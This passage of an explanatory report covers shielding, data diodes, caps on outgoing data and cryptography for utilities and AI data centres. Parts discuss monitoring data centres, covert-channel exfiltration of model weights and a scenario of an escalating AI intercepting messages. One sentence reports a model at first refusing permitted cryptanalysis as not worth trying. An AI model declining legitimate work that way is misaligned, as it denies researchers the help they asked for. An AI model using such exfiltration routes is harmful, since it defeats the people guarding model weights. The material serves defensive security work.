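### Shielding, jamming, sensing and inspection

MIRI wrote its survey, published on May 29, 2026, with arms control in mind. If countries agreed to limit what their AI chips may do, inspectors would want to monitor all data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner might try to get around the monitors, even by hiding special transmitters inside the servers. Purpose-built equipment like this is much faster than the software tricks in the table. The survey cites a laboratory link that used sound to send 17 megabits a second through 6 centimetres of steel.

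It proposes four layers of defence. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the hidden signal. Jammers add noise that the owner can't predict. Sensors monitor for signals that should not be there, and inspectors look for transmitters, aerials and hidden optical fibre. The first two layers add up, so if a cage reduces 62 dB to 22 dB, the jammer only has to supply the remaining 22 dB.

Jamming could hide a cheater's signals, but the inspectors control both the jammer and the sensors. They can subtract the jammer's known noise from what the sensors receive, a technique that has achieved a 39 dB reduction on ordinary radios, or they can switch the jammer off briefly, without warning, and listen.

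Inspection works by sampling. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden equipment, and inspectors take apart n racks at random and never miss anything, the chance of catching the owner is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one rack in ten has been tampered with, taking ten apart gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one that was. The racks cost around $4 million each, so an inspection that destroyed all ten would cost about $40 million. The rest of the equipment costs far less, an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, not counting guards.

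The survey is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The design also assumes an unusual opponent, one that loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. A thief who gets away with a secret may not care whether anyone finds the transmitter afterwards. The design also allows a leak of some kilobits per second, which is slow for copying a large AI model but fast enough to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in under a second.

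MIRI's list of possible channels is meant to be complete, though MIRI acknowledges that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps. The formula applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else, but only on the channels the defenders have thought to measure.

### What a cage is worth to a power or water company

The main threat to a power or water company is incoming commands. A cage can help against intrusion by radio, but not against commands that arrive by cable or on a contractor's laptop. Many of the PLCs in the July 2026 attacks on American water systems had a cellular modem, which a closed metal cage would have cut off. Unplugging the modem would have done the same at no cost. A cage is more useful against equipment the owner doesn't know about, such as a modem a contractor fitted years ago. If a pumping station depends on its radio link, the aerial has to stay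 outside the cage and connect through a cable, which can carry an attacker's commands as well as the operator's.

Covert channels can also carry data inwards. Zhan and colleagues mention one that uses heat to pass 8 bits an hour between neighbouring computers, and Guri and colleagues describe another that uses infrared light and security cameras to reach a network from hundreds of metres away. One bit might be enough to tell waiting software to begin. But an attacker can also program the software to start without a signal, as Stuxnet's makers did.

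Secrecy is a better reason to build a cage, though few plants have secrets that would justify the cost. A room that holds cryptographic keys may be worth shielding, with filters on its power cables. It also needs a rule that keeps phones and visitors' equipment well away from the computers, because the cage won't stop low-frequency magnetic signals. The longest range in the magnetic experiments was 1.5 metres, for a signal sent from a server, but a better sensor could extend it.

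A Faraday cage can also protect equipment from an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes damaging surges in wires and electronics. A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce one, as can a smaller device close by. The cage has to keep out enough energy to save the equipment, but a faint leak that would make it useless against spies may not matter. Every cable that enters needs surge protection, since an unprotected one would carry the pulse inside. A power company can shield a control room this way, but its transmission lines have to stay outside, where they can collect the pulse and carry it into the transformers.

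## One-way links and caps on data flow

A plant that needs a data cable can still limit what travels along it with a data diode or a cap on the transfer rate. Diodes are more useful against incoming commands, while caps work best for protecting very large secrets, such as advanced AI models.

### How an optical diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two glass fibres, one for each direction. The box at each end has a light source for sending and a detector for receiving. To make a data diode, a builder connects only one fibre, from the sender's light source to the receiver's detector. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, describe one they built from about $70 of ordinary parts. They covered the receiving box's unused light source with electrical tape. They had to feed some of the sending box's light back into its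 own detector, because the box would not transmit without an incoming signal.

A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so with software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may be able to change the rules. In a diode, the receiving side has no fibre for sending anything back. No software flaw in either computer changes that, so the protection doesn't weaken as AI models get better at finding flaws.

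An outward diode lets a plant send its pressures, temperatures and power output to the company's office. An attacker who controls the office network can read the figures, but can't log in to the plant or send it a command over that link. At the water utility in Monterrey, an outward diode between the office and the plant would have kept the attacker from reaching the login page. It would also have stopped the utility's staff from controlling machinery through that page.

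Story and den Besten use two formal models of computer security to explain what a diode guarantees in each direction. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them, which is the main reason nuclear plants use diodes. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system that can't send anything out keeps its secrets even after an attacker has taken it over. Armies and intelligence agencies use diodes for this purpose, letting data flow into a classified network but not out of it.

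Few other owners use diodes, perhaps because commercial ones can cost more than $100,000. The $70 version includes only the link, not the computers at either end or technical support.

### How diodes fail

Most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, the internet's usual method of reliable delivery, two computers exchange messages to set up a connection before any data moves, and the receiver then confirms what has arrived. A diode blocks the receiver's setup messages and confirmations. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the usual remedy for industrial protocols that run over TCP. A program on the plant's side of the diode imitates the distant computer and supplies the replies that the plant's equipment needs. A second program, on the far side, passes the data on to its destination. The drawback is that the plant's equipment receives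 a confirmation even if the data never got across.

Data sent through a diode sometimes goes missing, and the receiver can't ask for it again. When Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program could not keep up. With netcat, a simple and widely used transfer program, about one transfer in 16 failed. They made transfers reliable by adjusting the settings of two other programs and by writing their own, which sends the data more than once. Sending more slowly sometimes made things worse, so engineers can't assume that slowing down will help. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a diode "dropping handshakes" (blocking the messages that open a connection) as an example of how a badly deployed diode can harm a plant, and tells owners to get specialist advice before deploying one.

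A diode also protects only the cable it is installed on. Story and den Besten linked their sending and receiving computers with an ordinary two-way cable as well as the diode, so that one could control the other during the tests, and connected both to the university network. This was harmless in an experiment about lost data, but in a plant an attacker would use the two-way cable instead. Plants add such cables so that engineers can change settings or vendors can make repairs remotely. The consultant's line at Davis-Besse would have bypassed a diode just as it bypassed the firewall.

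Software updates raise the same problem because they have to enter the protected network. If staff bring them in on USB sticks, malware can still enter by the route Stuxnet used. An owner could add a second diode pointing inward, but it would carry a malicious update as readily as a genuine one. The two diodes together would also give an attacker two-way communication, although it would be much harder to use than an ordinary connection.

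Finally, a diode does not check whether the data is true. An attacker who got into the plant by another route can send false readings out through it, and people outside can't query the plant's equipment to check them. A grid operator might then count on a power station that has stopped. An attacker in the office could also alter genuine readings after they have crossed the diode, hoping a worried manager will phone the control room and ask for a harmful change. The plant's operators therefore need their own instruments, which they trust more than a call from the office.

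### Lampson's problem and the Orange Book

A diode can't keep secrets in when an owner must also send some data out. The alternative is to limit how much gets out. Lampson (1973) set out the reasoning in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data, for example to calculate a tax bill, and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner.

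The program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect, or send a message. It could also hide the data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to see the bill. Lampson estimated that a bill with a fixed format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also alternate between calculating and reading from the disk, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. This is a covert channel, and the ODINI experiment did much the same thing with a magnetic field. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get the message through however faint the effect, as long as it isn't zero.

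Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because almost any program needs help from the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests can leak data. The operating system could instead make the program follow a pattern the customer set in advance, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk requests, though this might use a lot of computing resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting the channel's capacity. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system, which is a reason for caution about MIRI's attempt at a complete list.

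The US Defense Department later specified how much leakage it would tolerate. Its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, and became a department standard in December 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes any covert channel faster than 100 bits a second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it would be odd to call a computer secure if it leaked secrets as fast as a terminal could display them. Channels slower than 1 bit a second were acceptable in most settings, since closing them tended to slow the computer down for its legitimate users. The guideline recommends that the system be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can notice a serious leak.

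These limits depend on the speed of 1980s equipment and the cost of doing better, not on the size of the secret. At 1 bit a second, a thief could copy a modern cryptographic key in about four minutes. At 100 bits a second, which was too fast under the guideline, copying an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take about 177 years.

### Size against time

The time a transfer takes is its size divided by the speed of the link:

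t = S / R,

where S is the size in bits and R the rate in bits a second. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. If each takes up one byte, or 8 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model contains 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits a second, roughly the kind of leak that MIRI's data-centre design would tolerate,

t = 560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds,

or about three and a half years.

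The table applies the same calculation to other items. The command is 12 bytes long and changes one value in a PLC, using the common industrial protocol Modbus/TCP. The page of text has about 500 words, or 3,000 characters. The add-on is a small file that adapts a general model to one customer's needs. The last column shows the traffic a large AI company might need to serve its customers.

| What crosses the link | Size in bits | At 1 bit a second | At 5 kilobits a second | At 1 terabyte a day |
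|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to a PLC | 96 | 1.6 minutes | 0.02 seconds | Almost instant |
| Cryptographic key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 0.05 seconds | Almost instant |
| One-page persuasive message | 24,000 | 6.7 hours | 5 seconds | Almost instant |
| 100-megabyte add-on for an AI model | 800 million | 25 years | 1.9 days | 9 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 560 billion | 17,700 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 hours |
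| 1-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 51 years | 1 day |

Caps on data flow protect large bodies of data but do little to stop short transmissions. Even a link of 1 bit a second, too slow for any plant's reporting, would delay a harmful command by less than two minutes. A message meant to manipulate an operator would take longer, but an attacker could still send it overnight. A utility's archive of engineering drawings falls in between. Copying 10 gigabytes at 5 kilobits a second would take about six months, but an attacker may need only a few of the drawings.

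The long times in the table are also somewhat optimistic. A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can store each parameter in half a byte and halve the transfer time. The cap has to apply to the combined flow over all outgoing links, because ten links with the same limit carry ten times as much as one. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a disk.

### AI data centres

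A cap on outgoing data suits a model's weights (essentially its parameters) because they are enormous. They are also worth stealing, since whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most stolen data, such as emails or source code, is small enough to slip out among ordinary traffic, but a limit on total uploads might prevent the theft of weights even if the attacker had complete control of the servers. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a limit in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. This holds for a superintelligence too, provided the cap can't be switched off and covers every exit.

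Anthropic adopted the idea in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits on outbound data as preliminary and experimental. To introduce them, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made intrusions easier to detect. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very hard to copy the model weights unnoticed, and said it might one day have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the limits made stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect.

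Outsiders can't judge how well the limits work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later disclosure, notes that Anthropic still listed the limits among ten controls but blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Anthropic does not claim these controls would stop a government's best hackers or a sophisticated insider, and says no leading AI developer has reached that standard.

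A company that sells AI can't set its cap on outgoing data lower than the traffic its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by one of Rinberg's team, gives a rough guess that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte. A thief who used the whole allowance could copy the model in a day. One reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A more careful thief who took 1% of the allowance would need 100 days, giving the company's security staff much longer to find the leak.

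Rinberg and colleagues try to lower the cap by shrinking the legitimate traffic. Text compresses much better than weights. Compressing the answers with a language model would extend the one-day minimum to about five days, or to about ten if the model is adapted to the subject. Asking the AI for shorter answers could double that again, at least for mathematics and coding problems.

In their most extreme method, a weaker model outside the protected area does the writing. It attempts the problem, and the stronger model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt. Each answer is one bit, so only ten bits leave the protected area, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a hard mathematics problem. If this always worked, copying the weights would take at least 250 days. But the method closed only 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7% to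 38% on harder ones, so it isn't ready for paying customers.

Caps also make it harder to train AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to withstand the most capable governments, including an operation with a thousand experts and a budget of up to a billion dollars. It calls for a physical limit on the data leaving the area that holds the model's weights, which would work even if every other protection failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Training one model in several data centres requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data between them, and the draft says this may become infeasible. As a speculative example, it suggests that the sites could exchange updates once a day by disk. People would then be carrying data in and out again, with the risks that Stuxnet and GoldenJackal exploited.

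Model weights lose value over time, so slowing their theft reduces what the thief gains. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a thief who spent three and a half years copying a model would have one that others could by then train with about a fortieth of the original computing power.

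The research ideas behind that improvement are valuable too, and a cap barely protects them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that ideas can leak through narrow channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but research ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND (2024) noted that a model's architecture, the design that researchers fix before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. This slows research, because people who can't discuss their work with colleagues are less likely to have their mistakes corrected or to learn what others have tried.

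RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre designed from the start to protect a finished model while people use it. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components do only what their designers intended. The centre must still receive questions and send answers, so the diodes can't close it off in either direction, but they can prevent a part that receives questions from also reading out the model's weights.

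The design gives up a lot of convenience because the centre has limited connections to the outside, its software is fixed, and few people may enter. A company that updates its AI every few weeks, or whose customers want it to browse the web and run programs, would find it hard to work this way. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It considers the technology ready, but recommends a detailed design and a prototype as the next steps.

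## Cryptography: what it guarantees and where it has failed

A data diode can't check whether a reading is true, and even a very slow link can carry a harmful command. Cryptography works on the message itself, so it can protect a link that an owner has to keep open. The one-time pad is mathematically proven to keep messages secret, but almost all cryptography in daily use relies on problems that nobody has published a quick way to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

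### Secrecy and authentication

A bank needs encryption to keep its messages secret and authentication to reject forged ones. A water utility mostly needs authentication, because a forged pump command can do far more harm than an intercepted tank-level reading.

The usual tool for authentication is a short number called a tag. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes the tag from the command and the key, and sends it with the command. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the result doesn't match the tag. An attacker without the key can only guess, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

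A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The signer uses a private key to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Vendors sign software updates this way because thousands of customers need to check an update and none of them should be able to forge one.

A tag doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine "open the breaker" command and sending it again next week. Good designs put a counter or timestamp in each message, or have the receiver first send a random number that the sender must use in computing the tag.

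Encryption alone gives no authentication. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message m with a bit of key k:

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver combines c with k again and gets m back. Suppose an attacker guesses that m is "open" and would prefer m′, "shut". The attacker replaces c with c ⊕ m ⊕ m′, and the receiver calculates

(m ⊕ k ⊕ m ⊕ m′) ⊕ k = m′.

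The command has changed, and the attacker never learned the key.

Authentication is also limited because a valid tag shows only that someone used the key, not why they used it. An attacker who controls an operator's workstation can send harmful commands with valid tags. Stuxnet's makers similarly signed drivers with stolen keys, and people can be deceived into using their own keys.

### Why industrial equipment accepts forged commands

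Modbus dates from 1979. Its 12-byte command for changing a value in a PLC contains a message number, a length, a device number, the action, the address and the new value. It has no field for a password, tag or signature, so the PLC carries out any correctly written command that reaches it. DNP3, which many North American power and water companies use to reach remote sites, dates from 1993 and adds a checksum to every message. The checksum catches errors from a noisy line, but anyone can calculate a correct one for a forged message.

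Older versions of Siemens' S7 protocol are little better. The attackers described in the August 2026 advisory by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA built their tools on a free software library for this protocol. On a poorly protected PLC, such tools can change the settings, control program and memory. They were easier to disguise because engineers' own software sends the same kinds of messages. The agencies tell owners to switch on the PLCs' password and write protection.

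Secured versions of these protocols exist. In 2018 the Modbus Organization published one that runs inside TLS, the protocol that protects websites. Both sides must present certificates, and a certificate can state a role, so a PLC can let one computer read values but not change them. The DNP3 standard has included an optional authentication scheme since 2010. When a remote station receives an important command, it sends back a random number, and the control centre must return a tag calculated from that number, the command and a shared key. The scheme does not encrypt commands or readings, which fits a power company's priorities.

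Adoption is slow for several reasons. Many older devices can't do the calculations. Both ends of a link have to support the new version, so a utility with 300 pumping stations may have to run old and new side by side for years. An attacker can use the old version for as long as it works. Someone also has to issue, renew and cancel keys and certificates, and an expired certificate can cut operators off from a healthy pump. Encryption hides commands from the monitoring tools that plants use to spot intruders. Some protection devices in substations have to exchange messages within a few milliseconds, which leaves little time for signatures. Owners who believe their plant is isolated may see no reason to make the change.

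Vendors have also made mistakes when adding cryptography to PLCs. In October 2022 the security company Claroty disclosed that it had extracted a secret key from a Siemens PLC. Siemens had built the same key into a whole family of PLCs, so anyone who extracted it from one could get past the access protection on the others. Newer Siemens software gives each PLC its own certificate, but owners have to update both the PLC and the engineering software to benefit.

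Mistakes like this support the July 2026 advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners to encrypt traffic on a phone company's lines with a dedicated device, never with the encryption built into OT devices. Their guide recommends two established methods, MACsec for Ethernet links and IPsec for links that use internet addresses. On IPsec links, the side of the device facing the phone company should handle only the encrypted tunnel's packets, and staff should manage the device only from trusted computers on the critical network.

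A separate device is easier to update or replace than a PLC, because the plant doesn't have to retest its control program. But it protects only the traffic between one such device and the next. Behind it, Modbus commands still travel without tags, and if an intruder in the control centre sends one, the device will encrypt and deliver it.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and therefore against a superintelligence, if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, kept secret and never reused. Claude Shannon published the proof in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

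Suppose the message has n bits and the attacker has intercepted c. For every possible message m there is exactly one key, c ⊕ m, that would have turned it into c. All 2ⁿ keys are equally likely, so the chance of seeing c is 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message was. The rule for updating probabilities then gives

P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c) = P(m) × 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(m).

Intercepting the message doesn't improve the attacker's odds of guessing it. A computer that tried every key would produce every possible four-letter message, including "open" and "shut", with no way to tell which is right. The attacker learns only when the message was sent and how long it is. Shannon also proved that a cipher with fewer keys than possible messages can't provide this secrecy, so the long key is unavoidable.

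As the "open" and "shut" example shows, a pad doesn't authenticate anything. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a method around 1980 that does, also without any limit on the attacker's computing power. In its simplest form, the two sides share secret random numbers a and b for each message, and the tag is

t = am + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number, m is the message written as a number below p, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. An attacker who sees one message and its tag can still choose among p equally likely pairs of a and b, and for any other message each possible tag fits exactly one of those pairs. The chance of a successful forgery is therefore 1/p. If p has 128 bits, that is roughly one in 10³⁸.

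Control commands are short enough to encrypt with a one-time pad, which people usually dismiss because its keys are so long. That objection holds for video or office files. A link that sends one 12-byte command a second needs 12 bytes of pad and 32 bytes for the authentication keys a and b. At 44 bytes a second, it uses about 1.4 gigabytes a year, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would last more than 40 years. The difficulty is handling the card. The owner has to generate the numbers properly, carry a copy to each end, guard both copies and erase what has been used. Anyone who copies the card can read and forge every message that still depends on it.

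Vermeer and Heitzenrater reserve the one-time pad for the most extreme case. In their scenario, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept them. As AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, add Faraday shielding, change to newer algorithms and finally use the pad. This order is reasonable, but the pad protects the message only in transit. If AIvan controls Alice's computer, it can read the message before she encrypts it.

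The Soviet Union showed what happens when someone breaks the rule against reuse. In early 1942, with the German army close to Moscow, the makers of Soviet pads printed thousands of pages twice. If two messages use the same key, the key cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The Soviets added digits instead of combining bits, but subtracting one message from another has the same effect. American codebreakers began working on the traffic in 1943, in a project later called Venona. They had to find the matching pairs among huge numbers of messages and then reconstruct the codebook that clerks had used before applying the pad. By 1980, when the project ended, they had read about 3,000 messages in whole or in part, many of them about Soviet spies. They read about half of the messages that the NKGB, the Soviet security service, sent in 1944, but under 2% of those from 1945, when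 few duplicate pages were left. Messages whose pages had no duplicate stayed unreadable, as the proof implies.

### AES-256 and the cost of trying every key

AES-256 needs only a 32-byte key, which can protect far more data than a pad of that size. It is one version of AES, the cipher NIST adopted in 2001 and most of the world now uses. Nobody has published a proof that AES is secure. Cryptographers trust it because they have attacked it for 25 years with little success. The best published attack on the full AES-256, from 2011, needs about 2^254.4 steps, compared with 2^256 to try every key.

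Trying every key is hopeless for physical reasons. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer uses at least kT ln 2 joules to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. Take 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, and suppose that testing a key means erasing just one bit. Real tests take thousands of operations. The total is

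2²⁵⁶ × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use as much energy as about 27 billion Suns emit in ten billion years. Landauer's limit applies to computers that erase information. In theory a computer can avoid erasing anything, but nobody has built one that does useful work on this scale.

A quantum computer would help less than people often assume. Lov Grover found in 1996 that it could search N possibilities in about √N steps, which is 2¹²⁸ steps for AES-256. Erasing that many bits at 3 kelvin would take only 10¹⁶ joules, roughly what a large power station generates in four months, so energy would no longer rule out the search, but time still would. Each step depends on the one before it, so at a billion steps a second one machine would need about 10²² years. Splitting the search among a million machines would make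 it only a thousand times faster.

A mathematical shortcut would matter far more, because the calculation above assumes that the attacker has to try the keys. If someone found a method that needed only 2⁶⁰ steps, a million processors each doing a billion steps a second would finish in about 20 minutes. No law of physics rules out such a method. A superintelligence would presumably look for one instead of trying to gather enough energy to test the keys, and the energy figure has no bearing on whether it would succeed.

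The design of ciphers like AES still gives some reason for confidence. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that designers deliberately make such ciphers messy and hard to untangle. He doubts that more intelligence alone will change this, but allows that AI might eventually make progress with entirely new techniques.

### Public keys and their replacements

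AES works only if both sides already have the same key. Two computers that have never shared one need public-key cryptography, which requires a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. Green points out that people have found only a handful of such calculations and that too few researchers have studied them to be certain that no good attack remains.

RSA, the oldest widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a similar problem with points on a curve. An attacker who knows a starting point G and the point xG, which results from adding G to itself x times, has to find x. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly, though no such computer is known to exist yet.

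Post-quantum cryptography uses problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. In 2024 NIST published standards for ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker in effect has to solve

b = As + e (mod q)

for the secret s, knowing A and b. Without e, a list of small random errors, this would be school algebra on a large scale. With the errors, the ordinary method fails because they grow at every step until they hide the answer. NIST also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that avoids lattices altogether but has much longer signatures.

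The mathematical problem behind a new cryptographic scheme can look hard for years and then turn out to be easy. SIKE, a scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that specialists in this kind of cryptography had not thought to apply. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key, so an attacker would have had to break both. This combination, called a hybrid, adds little overhead and still protects data if only the new scheme is broken.

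### What AI broke in 2026

In 2026, AI models attacked cryptography as well as software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes an attack by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. The model found a hidden symmetry, a way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself, that speeds up the search for the secret key. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength.

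The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The human operator was not a lattice expert and mostly advised on project management. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK.

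Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by 200 to 800 times. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so it is not a practical threat. An attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, improved much more. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has not been broken, but its safety margin looks thinner than before.

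Checking these results took longer than finding them. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model had at first refused to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied to be worth attacking, so developers can't treat a model's assessment that an attack is unlikely to succeed as evidence that a cipher is safe.

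On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers. Science and Technology Daily's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) reports that one describes a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some structured lattice problems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices. A newly formed group of 21 cryptographers judged that the attacks fell far short of breaking NIST's standards. Anthropic said the attacks reduced long-term confidence in this kind of cryptography.

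The weaknesses disclosed in December are more urgent because they affect cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms. The companies describe the flaws as mathematical and unrelated to the lattice papers, and say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that British officials also see "no immediate threat".

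Outsiders tried to work out the target from an advisory that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued on December 2. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA tells owners to look for elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, and does not list RSA as a concern. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys.

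Later reporting favours Valsorda. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, writes that the New York Times reported a weakness in only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October. Nobody has made public how much work an attack would take.

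| Method | Basis for trusting it | Effect of a large quantum computer | AI results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad with one-time tags | Mathematical proof | None | None |
| AES-256 | 25 years of failed attacks | Search falls to 2¹²⁸ steps | None on the full cipher |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | No fast method known for their lattice problems | No practical attack known | Faster quantum method for some related problems |
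| RSA | No fast method known for factoring on ordinary computers | Broken | Rumours, but nothing confirmed |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | No fast method known, until the December reports | Broken | Reported weakness of unknown severity |

Plants use elliptic-curve cryptography in many remote-access systems and in the signatures on software updates, often without their owners knowing. An attacker who could work out a vendor's secret key from its public key could sign malicious updates in the vendor's name.

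### The state of the migration

The NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems, and their suppliers, to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its existing rules, known as CNSA 2.0, already set a deadline of January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to follow "as soon as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

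The move to post-quantum cryptography is further along for key exchange than for signatures. Much web software can already agree on keys with a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve. Valsorda thinks owners should start with key exchange because spies can store today's encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. Signatures are harder to replace, since a system stays open to forgery until its owner has removed every vulnerable key it trusts. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, the NSA accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

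For a plant, signatures are a bigger problem than encryption, because a spy gains little by decrypting an old pump command, but a PLC bought in 2026 may still be checking updates with the same built-in key in 2040. The NSA warns that such keys can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and that some equipment may need new hardware. It advises buyers to require the new signatures now and to leave spare memory and processing power for later changes.

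Signature size is another obstacle. The NSA's rules call for the strongest version of ML-DSA, which has a 4,627-byte signature. A radio link running at 9,600 bits a second would need nearly four seconds to send that signature, even if the command it protects is only 12 bytes. A tag made with a shared key takes 16 bytes. An owner who controls both ends of a fixed link, such as one from a control centre to a substation, can have staff load the same random 256-bit key at each end and use AES for both encryption and tags. Such a link doesn't depend on elliptic curves, RSA or lattices, so neither a quantum computer nor the December discoveries would expose it. However, staff have to visit each site whenever the key has to change.

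### Weak random numbers, secret ciphers and coding errors

Attackers often have no need to solve the hard problem, because someone has made a mistake elsewhere or planted a weakness. Every key begins as a random number, for example. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. It has a secret internal number s and two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step its output comes from the point sQ, and its next internal number comes from sP. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = dQ for some secret number d. That person could recover sQ from the output and calculate

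d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

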